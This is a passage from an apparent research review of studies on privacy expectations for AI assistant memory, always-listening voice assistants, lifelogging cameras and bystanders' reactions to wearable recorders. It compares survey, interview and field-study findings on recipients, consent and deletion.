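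How sensitive people considered information was a poor guide to where they would accept it being sent. In a small preliminary survey, people rated medical diagnoses as more sensitive than their contacts. But respondents in the main survey were more willing to let organizations receive diagnoses than contacts.

The two surveys seem to disagree on whether the recipient matters, probably partly because they described different flows. Every recipient in the ChatGPT vignettes was an outsider whose help the user had not sought. Some recipients in Abdi and colleagues' survey needed the information to do what the user had just asked for, like a ride service that needs an address.

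Tran and colleagues also matched recipients with purposes at random, so a flow might have had a hospital personalizing advertisements or an insurer fighting terrorism. If people trust a hospital to assess mental health but distrust it as an advertiser, averaging over purposes can hide the difference. Tran and colleagues' main model had no terms for this kind of interaction, which the invented table illustrates. They acknowledge that their method can't isolate more complex flows without raising the risk of false positives. Abdi and colleagues built one such interaction into their design by distinguishing a skill that needed the data from one that did not.

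Fast reading may also have flattened the ChatGPT results. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues kept people on each vignette for at least five seconds, but they dropped the rule because the survey took noticeably longer and participants liked it less. Many people had evidently been spending less than five seconds on a paragraph with seven details, and someone who skims can miss the recipient as easily as any other detail.

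The format of the smart speaker survey may have had the opposite effect. Respondents rated several conditions, or several recipients, side by side in one list, which invites comparison. When a scenario stated a purpose, respondents rated "no condition" in the same list as options such as notification and deletion, and they judged it more harshly than a separate scenario that stated neither purpose nor condition. A stated purpose ought to make a flow more acceptable, as it did when the recipients were family and friends, so respondents probably rated "no condition" lower because they were comparing it with the other options in the list.

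An analyst who surveys users about an assistant's memory should borrow from both studies by giving each recipient a believable purpose, keeping the vignettes short enough to read, and testing at least the interaction between recipient and information type.

### Assistants that always listen

Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Users’ Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants*, surveyed 178 Americans about always-listening voice assistants, which were not yet on sale. Each participant listened to a real two-minute conversation between people at home, imagined being one of the speakers, and named services that an assistant could offer based on it. Participants then decided, for each service, whether to let the assistant use the conversation.

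Participants refused access to the conversation for 47 percent of the 517 services, allowed access to part of it for 25 percent and to all of it for 28 percent. They refused this often even though they had thought of the services themselves and rated most of them useful. People were more willing to allow access when they felt comfortable with a service, found it useful, judged the conversation less sensitive, or already owned a smart speaker. In a model that included these factors, the topic of conversation and the relationship between the speakers had no detectable effect on permission.

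About 30 percent of participants refused every service, 39 percent allowed them all, and 31 percent decided case by case, so an average would misrepresent the group. Researchers who vary the details of flows in a survey learn most from the people who decide case by case, and a default setting that suits those people will annoy many of the others.

Some participants gave reasons that had to do with relevance. For example, after a conversation in which someone's pregnancy came up, some rejected recommendations for baby products because the people talking were making dinner. The assistant would have had the facts right but misjudged the purpose of the conversation.

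Such devices are now on sale. Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025) mention Bee and Compass in *Overhearing LLM Agents*. Both transcribe the day's speech and, in the evening, produce a summary with suggested tasks.

It is hard to learn from a questionnaire how people react to privacy controls, so Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022), in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, let people try some. They invited 23 pairs of people who knew each other to plan a dinner, a weekend and a vacation over a video call while an assistant listened and put suggestions on a shared screen. A researcher played the assistant, running searches and pasting in the results with a delay of 5 to 25 seconds. Apps had to ask for permission before sending anything over the internet, such as when the weather app wanted to share the word "Hawaii".

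When the assistant asked permission every time, everyone agreed that it asked too often. In another version people could set lasting rules, such as always letting the weather app see locations, but nearly half were confused about what they were allowing, and some assumed a rule would expire after a day. In the last version the assistant appeared to learn their preferences and soon stopped asking. A slight majority preferred this to the rules, and the rest did not want software deciding for them. Many then liked the idea of an assistant that approves every request automatically and lets the user check the log afterwards, which they had not tried. But only a minority had opened the log during the sessions, mostly out of curiosity.

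The researchers also planted apps that asked for information they didn't need, such as a bedtime story app that requested whatever someone had just said about dinner or travel. Participants refused most of these requests and allowed fewer than a quarter. Most participants thought the requests were speech recognition errors, not attempts to collect data, so the permissions worked even though people misunderstood the threat. But when asked about reading a credit card number aloud near the device, all but one said they would want more protection than the permissions gave, and some said they would leave the room.

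Participants worried less about what the assistant heard than about what it might do unasked, such as buying tickets or messaging friends. Malkin and colleagues recommend that an assistant get the user's approval before taking any action with consequences, block financial and other sensitive topics by default, and listen continuously only during conversations the user has chosen.

When the same research group tested privacy designs in a mock app store, only three participants (1.4 percent) found the protections sufficient in both of the designs they saw (Egelman, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2021, *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity*).

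### What people think the assistant remembers

A user's rating of a memory feature means little if the user misunderstands how memory works. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.

Some participants thought memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others believed their chats went into the model's training data, where other users might access them. Still others, closer to the truth, thought the system picks out and summarizes points worth keeping. Several said they didn't know, and one participant who worked in AI research had never used the feature.

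Users' beliefs about what an assistant remembers affect what they are willing to say. Someone who thinks the assistant forgets everything when a new chat starts may mention a diagnosis without considering that it could appear in a letter the assistant writes five months later. Their comfort is then evidence that they accept a flow that ends with the chat, which is different from the actual flow. A survey can guard against this by stating in the vignette what the system stores and for how long.

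Participants gave fairly consistent answers about what a chatbot should remember. They were happy for it to keep coding formats, their document style and key points from textbooks, but wanted it to forget bank card and identity numbers, unpublished research, political views and home addresses. One participant wanted it to remember knowledge but not habits or ways of speaking, which would be difficult for a system that learns from everything a user writes.

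Participants wanted to approve a memory before the system saved it, delete it on a schedule, and see which memories had shaped an answer. They also wanted to know what the system inferred about them. One participant compared being the subject of such inferences to "running naked", and another wanted the chatbot to report its confidence in each one. Deletion did not fully reassure them, and one participant doubted that removing a memory from the screen would remove it from the company's database.

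### One disclosure, two recipients

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* reports interviews with people for whom an assistant's memory has an obvious benefit. A disabled researcher spoke for about an hour each with 12 disabled adults in the United States, most of them experienced users of assistants such as ChatGPT. Seven welcomed an assistant that carried information about their disability or body from one conversation to the next. A blind person does not want to explain in every session that they can't see the screen, and repeating information takes effort for someone who types slowly.

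Participants tended to tell the assistant what they needed and leave out their diagnosis. One mentioned a wheelchair when looking for places to go but never named the condition behind it, because no task required it. Participants gave diagnoses when they asked medical questions or expected the label to save them a long explanation.

Participants disagreed about whether an assistant is easier to confide in than a person, depending on whom they had in mind as the listener. Six thought mainly of the assistant itself, which needed the facts and didn't judge. One blind participant would rather tell an assistant about their sight than tell a ride service driver, because drivers had canceled after hearing about it. Three thought mainly of the company that stores the conversation, and they disclosed less than they would to a person they trusted.

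People therefore judged the same disclosure differently depending on whether they had the assistant or the company in mind. They treated the assistant as a discreet helper, and the company as they would any large institution that might lose their data or use it against them. One participant had written their disability into the assistant's standing instructions for convenience. After being quickly rejected for an internship at the company that made the assistant, they wondered whether someone there had read their history. There is no evidence that anyone had, but the suspicion shows how a disclosure that seemed fine when made to the assistant can look reckless once the user thinks of the company. The grouping is the researchers' interpretation. Two of the three participants who focused on the company were among the lightest users, so inexperience may explain part of the difference.

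The survey evidence calls for care because a question about whether "ChatGPT" may remember something leaves each respondent to decide who the recipient is. The average would combine answers from people who pictured the software with answers from people who pictured OpenAI.

These users were annoyed when an assistant used a true fact in the wrong context. One had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. After that, whenever it suggested a glass of water in the evening, it also reminded them to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. Another researched topics for clients, and the assistant began to list the clients' organizations as the participant's employers. Two participants judged whether an assistant should bring up a remembered fact by its relevance to the task, and one of them also wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing the fact up.

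The interviewer proposed a switch on each message that would let users decide whether the assistant should remember it. Four of the eight people who discussed the idea rejected it. One gave the most convincing reason, that nobody can know, when mentioning a fact, all the later occasions on which it will be relevant. Participants preferred to control which conversations a memory could enter, who could open the account, how long the system kept memories, and whether it told users when it was using them. Each preference had little support, sometimes from only one or two people, and several participants were reacting to the interviewer's suggestions.

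### Where surveys and interviews agree

The most consistent finding is that people accept a flow more readily when the recipient needs the information for the task at hand. This pattern appears in the ratings of relevant and irrelevant skills, the objection to baby products over dinner, and the complaints about the bottle cap.

Removing identifying information also made flows more acceptable in both kinds of study. Five of the 12 disabled participants were more open to a company reusing their information if it couldn't be tied to them and served a collective purpose such as research. But a research purpose made no difference in the ChatGPT vignettes, so the collective purpose may matter less than it seemed to in the interviews.

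There is less agreement on when to ask. Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted to approve memories one by one, but the people who got repeated requests from the simulated assistant found them irritating. Similarly, Abdi and colleagues' respondents ranked being able to review or delete data first among the conditions, narrowly ahead of anonymity, but few of Malkin and colleagues' participants looked at the log they had. People may value having a control they seldom use, so a designer who relied only on stated preferences might build a review page and assume that users were checking it.

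### What stated norms can't show

Nearly all of this evidence concerns imagined situations. Tabassum and colleagues' participants judged strangers' conversations, and Abdi and colleagues' respondents imagined what an assistant might pass on. Someone who accepts a flow in principle may be upset when their own landlord receives the information, while someone who rejects it may stop noticing it after a month of use.

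People's stated concerns can also be consistent with behavior that seems to contradict them. Of the ChatGPT users, 82 percent called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47 percent had sought health advice from ChatGPT and 27 percent had used it for mental health support. Tran and colleagues describe this as a disconnect, but their vignettes were about passing conversations to outsiders, and someone can reasonably tell a chatbot about a symptom while objecting to an insurer reading it. Participants also doubted that their chats would stay private, which is still puzzling, though some had presumably decided that the advice was worth the risk.

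Most samples lean toward people who already use the product or who volunteer for studies of it. All of Tran and colleagues' respondents used ChatGPT, and 65 percent of Malkin and colleagues' participants had a smart speaker. People who refuse such devices on privacy grounds are the least likely to be included. It is unclear which way this skews the results. Tabassum and colleagues found owners more willing to be overheard, while Abdi and colleagues, who deliberately included as many non-users as users, found the non-users slightly more accepting.

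The studies also cover few countries. The ChatGPT survey, both studies of listening assistants and the disability interviews took place in the United States, and the memory interviews took place in China. Zhang and colleagues suspect Western users would be more cautious than their participants, but did not test this.

These studies also asked people mainly about information concerning themselves. Abdi and colleagues left out cases where a user talks about somebody else, to keep the survey manageable. A recorder worn around other people captures a great deal of such talk, and the people it overhears need to be surveyed separately.

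Researchers can make the questions less hypothetical by asking about conversations respondents have just had. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity* (Egelman, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2020) described a phone app that would ask people at home what they had recently talked about, what a listening device could have done with the conversation, and what would have worried them about it. Respondents would still be giving opinions about an imagined device, whereas people who wore lifelogging cameras had to decide each day whether to leave them on.

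## What wearers of lifelogging cameras did

In field studies of lifelogging, wearers could stop the camera during the day and sort the pictures in the evening by who might see them. Most of the evidence comes from small groups of students who wore a camera for a few days.

### A week with a phone around the neck

For *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras* (2014), Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues gave 36 undergraduates at Indiana University a phone to wear on a bright red lanyard for a week. An app on the phone took a picture every five minutes from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. and logged location and sound levels, but it did not record conversations. Wearers could pause the app for 15, 30 or 60 minutes, or delete everything it had collected in the last 15, 30 or 60.

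Each evening the students reviewed the day's pictures on a website. They deleted any they wanted out of the study and explained each pause in recording. Then they marked the pictures they would not be comfortable sharing with each of four audiences: close friends and family; other friends and family; coworkers, classmates and acquaintances; and everyone. For a sample of pictures they also gave reasons. The analysis covers 14,744 pictures from three days, about 410 per student.

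In terms of contextual integrity, the wearer was the sender, each audience was a possible recipient, and the picture determined the subject and the information type.

### Stopping the camera or sorting the pictures

The students had three ways to keep a picture out of the record.

| Control | Students who used it | Amount of use | Most common reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before capture | 30 of 36 | 6.3 times per student over three days, on average | Recording prohibited (35%), bathroom (35%) |
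| Delete on the phone | 7 of 36 | One to five times each | Bathroom (38%), nudity nearby (24%) |
| Delete in the evening | 20 of 36 | 476 pictures, 214 of them by one student | No reason given (59%), unusable picture (33%) |

Pausing prevented more pictures than the table suggests. A 15-minute pause prevents three pictures and an hour's pause twelve, so the average student's pauses prevented between 19 and 76 pictures. In the evening, 16 students deleted nothing. Leaving out the student who deleted 214, the median number deleted among the others was four.

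Hoyle and colleagues think some people would rather stop the camera than face a long review later. In interviews, students said they would rather take the device off before entering a bathroom than delete the pictures afterwards. For *Exploring Lifelog Sharing and Privacy* (2016), Chowdhury, Ferdous and Jose lent a wearable camera to 15 postgraduates in Glasgow for two or three days. The 14 who uploaded their pictures had about 900 each and complained that reviewing them took too long, though they spent an average of only nine and a half minutes on it, well under a second per picture.

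However, the pauses are weaker evidence of the students' own norms than they seem. The researchers' written rules, printed in *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras (Supplemental Materials)*, forbade recording in restrooms, locker rooms and bedrooms, and anywhere that banned photography. About 70 percent of the pauses were for bathrooms or prohibited places, so in most cases the students were doing what the researchers had asked. Only about one pause in ten was to avoid photographing someone nearby or because of nudity. Hoyle, Kapadia and Crandall (2015) acknowledge in *Challenges in Running Wearable Camera-Related User Studies* that the safeguards made the study less realistic. The pauses are good evidence that people can follow such rules when the control is easy to use.

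Away from home, pauses made up 61 percent of the times students used a control, and evening deletions made up 35 percent. At home, the figures were 45 and 54 percent. One possible reason for the difference is that a wearer who sees a sign or a classroom door knows in advance to stop recording, while at home there are no such cues.

### Sharing by default

The students were willing to share 92.4 percent of the pictures with all four audiences and 3.8 percent with none. The audience made a difference for the remaining 4 percent or so. Twenty-five of the 36 students would share more than 90 percent of their pictures with everybody, and two would share less than 10 percent.

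When students explained why they would share a picture, they said 82 percent of the time that there was no good reason not to. The most common explanation for withholding one, at 36 percent, was that there was no good reason to share it. Most of the pictures were too dull for anyone to care much either way. The form also favored sharing, because students marked only the pictures they wanted to withhold, and a student who marked nothing shared everything. The 92 percent refers only to pictures left after the pauses and deletions.

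The other, more specific reasons for withholding pictures were objects in the picture (31 percent), the place (23 percent) and the people (18 percent). Only 4 percent of the explanations mentioned violating someone else's privacy. Students were clearly less likely to share pictures with a computer monitor in view (87 percent) than those without one (95 percent), but the mere presence of people made no clear difference.

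In 2015 the Indiana team reexamined the pictures and the students' comments to work out what made some pictures private. Wearers wanted to protect their own and other people's private information, but they also cared about the impression a picture gave of them, so a picture can be sensitive without revealing a secret. In a talk titled *Pragmatic Privacy Controls in an Era of Sensor-Enabled Computing*, team member Kapadia (2017) reduces sensitivity to what the wearer is doing, where, with whom, and near what objects.

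The objects in a picture don't by themselves determine whether the wearer wants to share it. Screens appeared in 28.6 percent of the Indiana pictures that Korayem, Templeman and colleagues (2016) used to test automatic screen detection in *Enhancing Lifelogging Privacy by Detecting Screens*. They note that some gamers enjoyed sharing pictures of key moments in a video game but might want to withhold pictures of a screen showing a private application. In contextual integrity, a game and an email are different types of information, even when the same monitor displays them.

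### Friends and housemates with cameras

In *Logging you, Logging me* (2017), Price, Stuart and colleagues set out to repeat the Indiana study in Britain. They made one important change by recruiting their 26 University of Exeter students in seven groups of friends or housemates, so that people who spent time together were all wearing cameras. The team could not obtain the original equipment, so they built a bright red camera with a flashing light. It took a picture every five minutes and had a button to delete the latest one, but no pause button.

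The Exeter students deleted 29 percent of their 5,628 pictures, mostly in the evening. Price and colleagues present this reliance on evening review as agreement with the Indiana study, but Hoyle and colleagues had reported the opposite preference. The missing pause button is the most likely explanation for the difference. Some Exeter students switched the camera off during long, repetitive activities so they would have fewer pictures to delete later, which fits the Indiana explanation.

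They were also more selective about audiences. Of the usable pictures they kept, they would share 79 percent with everyone, 17 percent with only some audiences, and 2 percent with nobody. The table compares how often the two groups shared pictures with and without certain features.

| Feature of the picture | Indiana, with | Indiana, without | Exeter, with | Exeter, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
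| Computer monitor | 87.2% | 94.6% | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| Any other person | 92.7% | 92.5% | 78.7% | 81.9% |
| Strangers, not companions | – | – | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| Alcohol or tobacco | – | – | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| Bathroom | – | – | 35% | 80.5% |

The Exeter students did not show the Indiana students' reluctance to share photos of screens. One Exeter student explained that the screen showed only "normal stuff", such as Netflix or Facebook. Price and colleagues suggest that the Indiana students, most of whom studied computing, were more aware of privacy risks than the Exeter students, many of whom studied psychology. The two groups may also have had different things on their screens.

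Price and colleagues say that their Exeter students protected strangers, as the Indiana wearers had, and the students were less willing to share pictures of people they were not interacting with. But the interviews suggest that concern for strangers' privacy may not have been the reason. Students described strangers in the background as not private, and one remarked that a gym or library was full of faces anyway. Price and colleagues concede that the students may have had less interest in sharing pictures of people they didn't know. The Glasgow wearers said they worried less about strangers than about people they knew. It is safer to conclude that wearers thought about other people's privacy but did not clearly protect strangers more than friends.

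The smaller differences in the Exeter data also need caution because the statistical tests treated every picture as independent evidence, although one person's evening in a pub can produce dozens of similar pictures. The gap between pictures with and without other people only just passed the usual threshold for significance and could easily be due to chance. The gaps for alcohol and bathrooms are much larger.

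The groups also made their own rules. One agreed not to post pictures of each other on Facebook but shared them in its existing WhatsApp chat. One member posted a funny picture of a fellow wearer there, but didn't post a funny picture of a flatmate, who had no camera, in the flat's chat. Another group applied the same rule to everyone, and its members deleted any picture in which a friend looked bad. These rules are transmission principles, and the students seem to have adapted them from the rules of their friendships. Across the whole sample, the students were about as willing to share pictures of other wearers as pictures of anyone else, so wearing a camera did not count as consent to wider sharing.

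Norms about recording varied within the home and between bars. Two groups who lived together found it easy to wear the cameras at home. A student whose flatmates had no cameras felt comfortable recording in her bedroom but intrusive in the shared kitchen, where people walked around in pajamas. Another got used to switching the camera off when a particular flatmate came into the room. One group wore the cameras to the student bar but not to a public one, because they expected other students to be more understanding. A single default for "home" or "bar" would have missed these distinctions.

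Some of the wearers' decisions had little to do with privacy. One student left the camera off when she first met a childhood friend of her boyfriend's, for fear of seeming like a "weird girl with a camera". The wearers in *lifelogging in the wild*, a field study with a small clip-on camera, also went to some trouble to make it blend in. Designers will therefore sometimes be wrong if they take every pause in recording as a sign of sensitive information.

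### Which parameters mattered

The type of information had the clearest effect on sharing. In Exeter, alcohol or tobacco lowered the sharing rate by 19 percentage points. Gupta, Crane and Gurrin (2020), in *Considerations on privacy in the era of digitally logged lives*, found a similar pattern in Dublin. They collected 64,837 images from 25 people over two days each and discussed with each wearer which pictures to keep private, share with family and friends, or make public. Wearers wanted to keep personally identifying and professional information to themselves. They would show family moments and daily routines to family and friends, and other pictures could be public.

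The Dublin wearers tended to be cautious about sharing, whereas the Indiana students shared almost everything. Much of this difference may come from how the researchers asked. On the Indiana form, an unmarked picture counted as shareable, while the Dublin researchers discussed three levels of access with each person in a meeting. The cameras also collected different numbers of images, about 1,300 a day in Dublin and fewer than 140 in Indiana. No study has determined how much each difference matters.

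Recipients mattered less than the smart speaker survey would suggest, at least in Indiana. But all the audiences in these studies were people, and none were advertisers, insurers or the police. Location mattered most when the pictures were taken. Once students had paused their cameras in places where recording was clearly wrong, location made little difference to sharing, except for the bathroom pictures that were taken anyway in Exeter.

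The students made all their decisions under one transmission principle. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and the students knew that nobody else would see the pictures. Some in Exeter said they had kept embarrassing ones for that reason. Any wider sharing was hypothetical, and in this respect the field studies resemble surveys.

Chowdhury and colleagues asked the same people to rate ten influences on sharing three times: before they had heard of the camera, after they had read a description of it, and after they had worn it. Reading the description did not significantly change their ratings. After wearing the camera, people gave much more weight to where a picture was taken, which familiar faces it showed, and whether it let others track their activities. The average rating for location rose from 2.8 to above 4 on a five-point scale. The result is tentative because the study had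 15 volunteers and no comparison group, but it gives reason to doubt that reading a vignette can substitute for experience.

Answers to general questions about privacy were also a poor guide to behavior. In Exeter, students' scores on a standard privacy scale had no detectable relation to how much they deleted or shared, though a group this small could have revealed only a fairly strong relation. Wearers also differed a good deal from one another. In Indiana, 25 students would show nearly all their pictures to all four audiences, while two would show hardly any to all four. Such different habits may coexist with shared expectations. *Privacy Norms and Preferences for Photos Posted Online* (Hoyle, Stark and colleagues, 2020), a vignette survey of 279 people, found that people have common expectations about which online photos are private.

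### From photo albums to AI assistants

The wearers judged whether another person could look at a picture, not whether a model could analyze it, which is a different information flow. The survey materials in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, list AI analysis separately from sharing and storage, so that people can express concern about one and not the others.

The most common reason for sharing a picture was that there was no reason not to, which is especially weak support for letting software analyze it. A friend would find a picture of a desk boring, but a model with a month of such pictures could work out when the wearer arrives late, who has stopped coming to lunch, and which afternoons the desk is empty. Software can also find details that a viewer may miss, such as the account numbers Korayem and colleagues mention, which become visible only after zooming in. The wearers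 approved pictures one at a time, and nobody asked them about conclusions drawn from the whole collection. The Glasgow wearers' growing concern about tracking suggests that they might have answered differently if asked.

In a more recent study, *Behavior Latticing* (2026), models did analyze the recordings, inferring people's motivations from screenshots of their computers. Participants could pause recording at any time and delete screenshots before the model processed them, and a filter discarded images containing keywords from sensitive areas such as finance and health. The screenshots stayed on participants' devices, and the models ran on university servers. Accepting analysis on these terms does not mean accepting it from a company that keeps the record on its own servers.

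Time also limits how much people can review. The Indiana students reviewed three days of pictures for the study, on the day the phone took them or soon after, while they still remembered what had happened. A phone that took one picture every five minutes for 14 hours a day would take more than 61,000 in a year. Reviewing them would take nearly 11 hours even at the hurried Glasgow pace, and assistants that record speech or video collect far more material.

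A longer record also outlasts the circumstances in which the wearer approved it. A student might share a picture of a partner and want it deleted after they separate. The four audiences change too, as classmates become employers or clients. These studies asked for one decision per picture, so they can't show how often people would change their minds or whether they would remember that the picture existed.

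Long trials with AI recorders could answer such questions, but they are hard to run with people outside the research team. *VisionClaw* (2026) is a study of an AI agent that sees and hears through smart glasses. Four members of the team wore the system in their daily lives for parts of February and March 2026. The team gave privacy as one reason for not recruiting outsiders.

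## Finding out what bystanders accept

The wearers in those studies could pause the camera, delete a picture or leave the device at home, but the people in front of the camera could not. Bystanders don't choose the product, often don't know that it is running, and can't see or correct what it keeps. The colleague who mentioned her clinic appointments at lunch would have to learn that her companion was wearing a recorder, find out which company held the transcript, and persuade someone to remove a line she had never read.

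A bystander who is talking to the wearer has chosen to tell them something and can ask about the device, while a stranger at the next table is talking to someone else. Neither expects the device to receive what they say, but only the conversation partner has a relationship with the wearer that might determine what happens to the recording.

### Questions on a card after a conversation

The Personal Audio Loop was a memory aid that ran on a mobile phone, recorded the surrounding sound continuously, and let the user replay recent audio before it erased the recording. The team that built it wanted to know what users' conversation partners would think of it. In *Prototyping and Sampling Experience to Evaluate Ubiquitous Computing Privacy*, Iachello, Truong and colleagues (2006) distrusted ordinary surveys because people asked about privacy in the abstract tend to state principles they don't follow.

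After ordinary conversations in their daily lives, three researchers handed the other person a card that described a recording device and asked them to suppose it had been running. The team called this method a paratype because it tests an imagined technology alongside a real experience. The researchers gave out 45 cards and got 41 usable answers.

| Question about the conversation that had just ended | Average answer, from 1 (not important or not likely) to 5 (very) |
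|---|---|
| How important is it that the user tells you? | 3.8 |
| How important is it that the user asks permission to record? | 3.8 |
| How important is it that the user asks before copying the audio? | 4.0 |
| How important is it that the user asks before replaying it to others? | 4.3 |
| How likely is it that you would ask the user to erase it? | 2.3 |

Only seven people gave a 4 or 5 to the last question. 43 percent would have let the user keep the recording for as long as they needed it, whereas the designers had expected people to tolerate storage for ten minutes to an hour. Respondents cared more about who else might hear the recording than about how long it existed.

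Participants were more likely to want a recording erased if they considered the conversation confidential (a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match). Whether they considered it confidential did not significantly correlate with whether the topic was one that data protection law treats as sensitive, such as health or finances. A device that protected only the legal categories would therefore miss much of what people consider confidential.

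*Encountering SenseCam* (Nguyen, Marcu and colleagues, 2009) studied reactions to the SenseCam in real-life situations in two North American and two European locations. People said they would tolerate the camera for particular purposes. They typically wanted to know about it, to consent to recording and to give permission before anyone shared the data, but they were unlikely to ask for deletion or take other action. The same pattern holds for pictures as for sound. People's answers also varied with where they lived.

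The camera's stated purpose may have made people more lenient. Nguyen and colleagues presented it mainly as an aid for people with impaired memory or sight, and Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno note in *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014) that this could affect reactions. Bystanders may be less accepting of a recorder sold to anyone who wants meeting notes.

### Thirty-one people in Seattle cafés

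In the spring and summer of 2013, Denning and her colleagues interviewed 31 strangers over 12 sessions in eight cafés. One researcher sat in the café wearing display glasses with a dummy camera attached, while another watched the room and then approached customers.

Sixteen people were indifferent to being near such a device, 12 reacted negatively and one positively, and six expressed more than one of these feelings. Yet 17 wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording them. Seven did not want this or did not care, and the other seven gave no clear answer. Some who wanted to be asked admitted it would be impractical, and others doubted they could get their way.

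Their reasons closely match the parameters of an information flow. Most said that the place mattered and named bathrooms, bedrooms and other people's homes as off limits. Their activity mattered too, and one woman did not want a stranger's glasses pointed at her at a cash machine. Many also judged the person wearing the glasses. A retired marine biologist said he would size up the wearer and not mind if the person looked ordinary. Some trusted individuals more than companies and governments, while others trusted individuals less because they are not accountable to anyone.

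Several people worried about what could happen if someone identified them. A foster parent did not want strangers to recognize the children in her care, and a social services worker thought of domestic violence victims whose former partners might find them. These harms depend on who later receives the information, often someone the wearer has never met.

The interviews took place in one city with many technology companies. The interviewer also did not approach people absorbed in a laptop or deep in conversation, whom a microphone would record while they were unguarded.

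### Wearers and bystanders judge the same scenes

*In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 people who kept diaries about wearing camera glasses and were then interviewed. They thought the recording lights were ineffective and believed the glasses looked so ordinary that people who didn't know the product wouldn't notice the camera. They felt responsible for protecting bystanders' privacy and found this a burden.

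*Mind the Gap* compared the views of 293 bystanders and 232 wearers in China on recording in six scenes: a street, a shopping mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym. Wearers rated recording as reasonable in all six on a seven-point scale, from 5.9 in the street with travel companions to 4.2 in the gym among strangers. Bystanders' concern averaged 5.1, and wearers' concern about affecting bystanders averaged 4.6.

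The researchers asked bystanders what they would want from a wearer, and asked wearers what they would be willing to provide. Over all six scenes, the groups differed reliably on two items, both conditions on the flow of information. Bystanders wanted more control over where a recording went and more prior consent than wearers would offer. In the gym, the gaps were about one point on control of sharing and 0.8 on consent.

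Some of the difference may come from recruitment. The bystanders came from university mailing lists, and the wearers from smart-glasses enthusiast groups and brand forums. Fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever owned such glasses, so most were imagining their role, as the bystanders were. Among the wearers, people who knew the devices better were less concerned about others' privacy, while bystanders were concerned regardless of how much they knew. A company that asks its experienced customers about bystanders will probably underestimate bystanders' concerns.

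### What the commenters feared

The 5,053 comments on the Looki L1 came from a wider public, though only from people who chose to comment. Ma and colleagues gathered 2,711 comments in English and 2,342 in Chinese, posted between August and December 2025 on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They removed posts by the company's official accounts, used software to group the comments in each language by topic, and read samples from each group.

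Commenters in both languages compared the device to dystopian fiction, saw its value for people with dementia, and asked whether recording people in public without their consent was legal. Some thought privacy was already lost, writing, for example, "we gave up privacy years ago". People who feel this resigned probably wouldn't object to a stranger's camera, but it would be hard to call that acceptance.

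English- and Chinese-language commenters worried about different recipients of the data. English-language commenters feared hackers and large technology companies. Chinese-language commenters more often imagined employers using such devices to squeeze workers, or the government using them to keep permanent records of citizens, and many described the technology as inevitable. Some English-language commenters welcomed the device as a witness in private quarrels, but that use looks different to the partner whose words become the evidence.

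Ma and colleagues do not report how common each theme was, and the comments don't show whether a writer was thinking as a buyer or as a bystander. An analyst can use the comments to choose which recipients of information a survey should ask about, since a list of flows written in California might include an advertiser but leave out the employer or the government.

### Why wearers hear so few complaints

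People who carry these devices tend to report that others don't mind. Iachello and colleagues report that in a short trial of the audio memory aid, users said conversation partners often did not object once they knew what it was for and that it kept nothing permanently. A reporter who photographed strangers near Times Square for TechRadar's *Ray Ban Meta glasses made me feel creepy* found that people smiled or waved, and that "Nobody got angry." But the inventor Steve Mann, who has worn electronic eyewear in public for years, reported that a staff member at a Paris McDonald's assaulted him over it in 2012.

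The café interviews resolve part of the puzzle. More people wanted to be asked than felt negative about the glasses, so some people who wanted to be asked had no strong objection to being recorded. In the theory's terms, they accepted the flow under one transmission principle, permission, and their silence does not show that they accept it without permission. Interviews also probably overstate how much people mind, because it is easy to say yes when an interviewer asks whether a stranger should seek your permission.

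Many bystanders don't know when a device may be recording them. Eleven of the 31 people in the cafés had not noticed the glasses, even though the interviewer favored customers who seemed to have seen them. *An Exploration of User and Bystander Attitudes About Mobile Live-Streaming Video* (Faklaris, Blevins and colleagues, 2019) describes a team member who walked through a crowd of about 90 soccer fans in the American Midwest, holding up a phone and narrating the scene as if she were broadcasting. Only 15 people visibly reacted. At a rooftop gathering all ten guests looked at her, but most of the 20 people interviewed at the two events thought she was filming, taking audio notes or on a video call, and some suspected Pokémon Go. The signs of recording are smaller with wearables. ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026) reports a Security.org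 survey in which only 20 percent of adults were very confident they could recognize camera glasses.

Iachello and colleagues suggest that people who know about a recorder say nothing because they want to avoid an awkward scene. They suspect that their respondents would have been even less likely to ask for deletion had the recorder been real. The bystanders in *Mind the Gap* expected to put up with a recording in silence in 10 to 15 percent of cases in most scenes, but 35 percent would do so in a work meeting, where objecting to a colleague or a manager can have consequences.

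Depending on the scene, 52 to 80 percent of them also said they would avoid the camera, while 26 to 51 percent would ask the wearer to stop. A wearer could easily miss that someone is avoiding the camera, because a person who turns away or changes seats looks like one who was leaving anyway.

Bystanders' silence should be more informative when they can see the camera, since they have a chance to move or complain. Students in Indiana and Exeter wore conspicuous devices, which gave their friends that chance. But people can see a device without understanding it, as the rooftop guests did, and a recording light doesn't show whether the picture goes to the wearer's album or to a company's model. In *Mind the Gap*, only 41 percent of bystanders and 35 percent of wearers considered the light sufficient.

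Studies also miss objections because wearers avoid the situations that would provoke them. Users of the audio memory aid switched it off in some settings and in others did not mention it, to avoid explaining it again. The students in Hoyle and colleagues' study paused their cameras in places where recording was forbidden. Established users may also have stopped looking for problems. Bhardwaj and colleagues' diary study included six existing users of the glasses and nine new ones, and the new users reflected more critically on the glasses than the existing users did.

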